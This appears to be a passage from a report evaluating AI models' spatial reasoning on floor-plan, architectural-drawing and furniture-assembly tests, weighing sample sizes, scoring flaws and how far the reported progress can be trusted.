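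Twelve apartments is also a very small sample. If the scores for single apartments have a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, an average over 12 of them has a standard error of about 0.07. The human average over many apartments could then plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.73, a range that also includes the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing Gemini's plans with the human plans for the same 12 apartments would be more informative.

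Andon Labs writes that the best models use the notepad to collect knowledge about typical apartment layouts. An agent might note that bathrooms are usually small and open onto a hall, and then draw them that way when the photographs are unclear. This is sensible, but it could raise the score even if the model doesn't read the photographs any better. Giving the agents photographs of the wrong apartment, like the swapped screenshots on GUI-PRIMITIVES, would show how much they rely on typical layouts.

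Even so, the progress is probably real. The baseline already consists of typical floor plans, so a model can't score much above it just by drawing a generic apartment. GPT-6 Astra also scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.7 under the same flawed scoring rules. The models have mainly improved at identifying which rooms connect and which are larger. The tests on historical diagrams and with geometry engines are better evidence of how well models handle exact relations, such as parallel lines and tangents.

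### An architect's test

In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (2026), the architect Stephen Gallagher examined drawings made by 13 models. He gave them rough sketches of a simple house and, as an example, a full set of construction drawings for a different house. The models had to produce a full set for the sketched house without computer-aided design software.

No model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was the only one to correctly draw the roof, which has two different slopes. Its first draft had mistakes along the roof's edges, but the model corrected them after Gallagher marked them. Gallagher judged the finished drawings good enough to obtain a building permit.

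This is a much harder test of geometry than Blueprint-Bench, because the walls, roof and views of the house all have to fit together. But the results are only one architect's opinion of one house. Gallagher gave Opus 5.5 the most feedback, because its first draft was the best, and gave the worst models none, so the final drawings exaggerate the differences between models. The sketches also supplied the layout, which an agent in Blueprint-Bench has to work out from photographs.

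### Finding mistakes in furniture

Models have improved even faster at comparing a photograph with instructions. Epoch AI tests whether they can find assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model in November 2025 was right 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026. To find a mistake, a model has to work out the furniture's three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and spot what differs from the correct assembly, such as a bracket facing the wrong way.

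The test has only 60 photographs, according to *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written Chinese news item from DoNews. A score of 80% on so few photographs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but a rise from 28% is far too large to be due to chance.

DoNews also describes the furniture in all the photographs as deliberately misassembled. If that is right, the test doesn't measure how often a model reports mistakes in correctly assembled furniture, which matters to anyone who uses a model to check their work. The model also only has to identify the mistake, and can presumably do so in words. It could correctly report that a shelf is upside down and still be unable to mark the shelf's corners in the photograph.

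GPT-6 Astra typically took about three minutes per answer, which is still too slow to guide someone through the assembly as they work, according to gen-ai.news.
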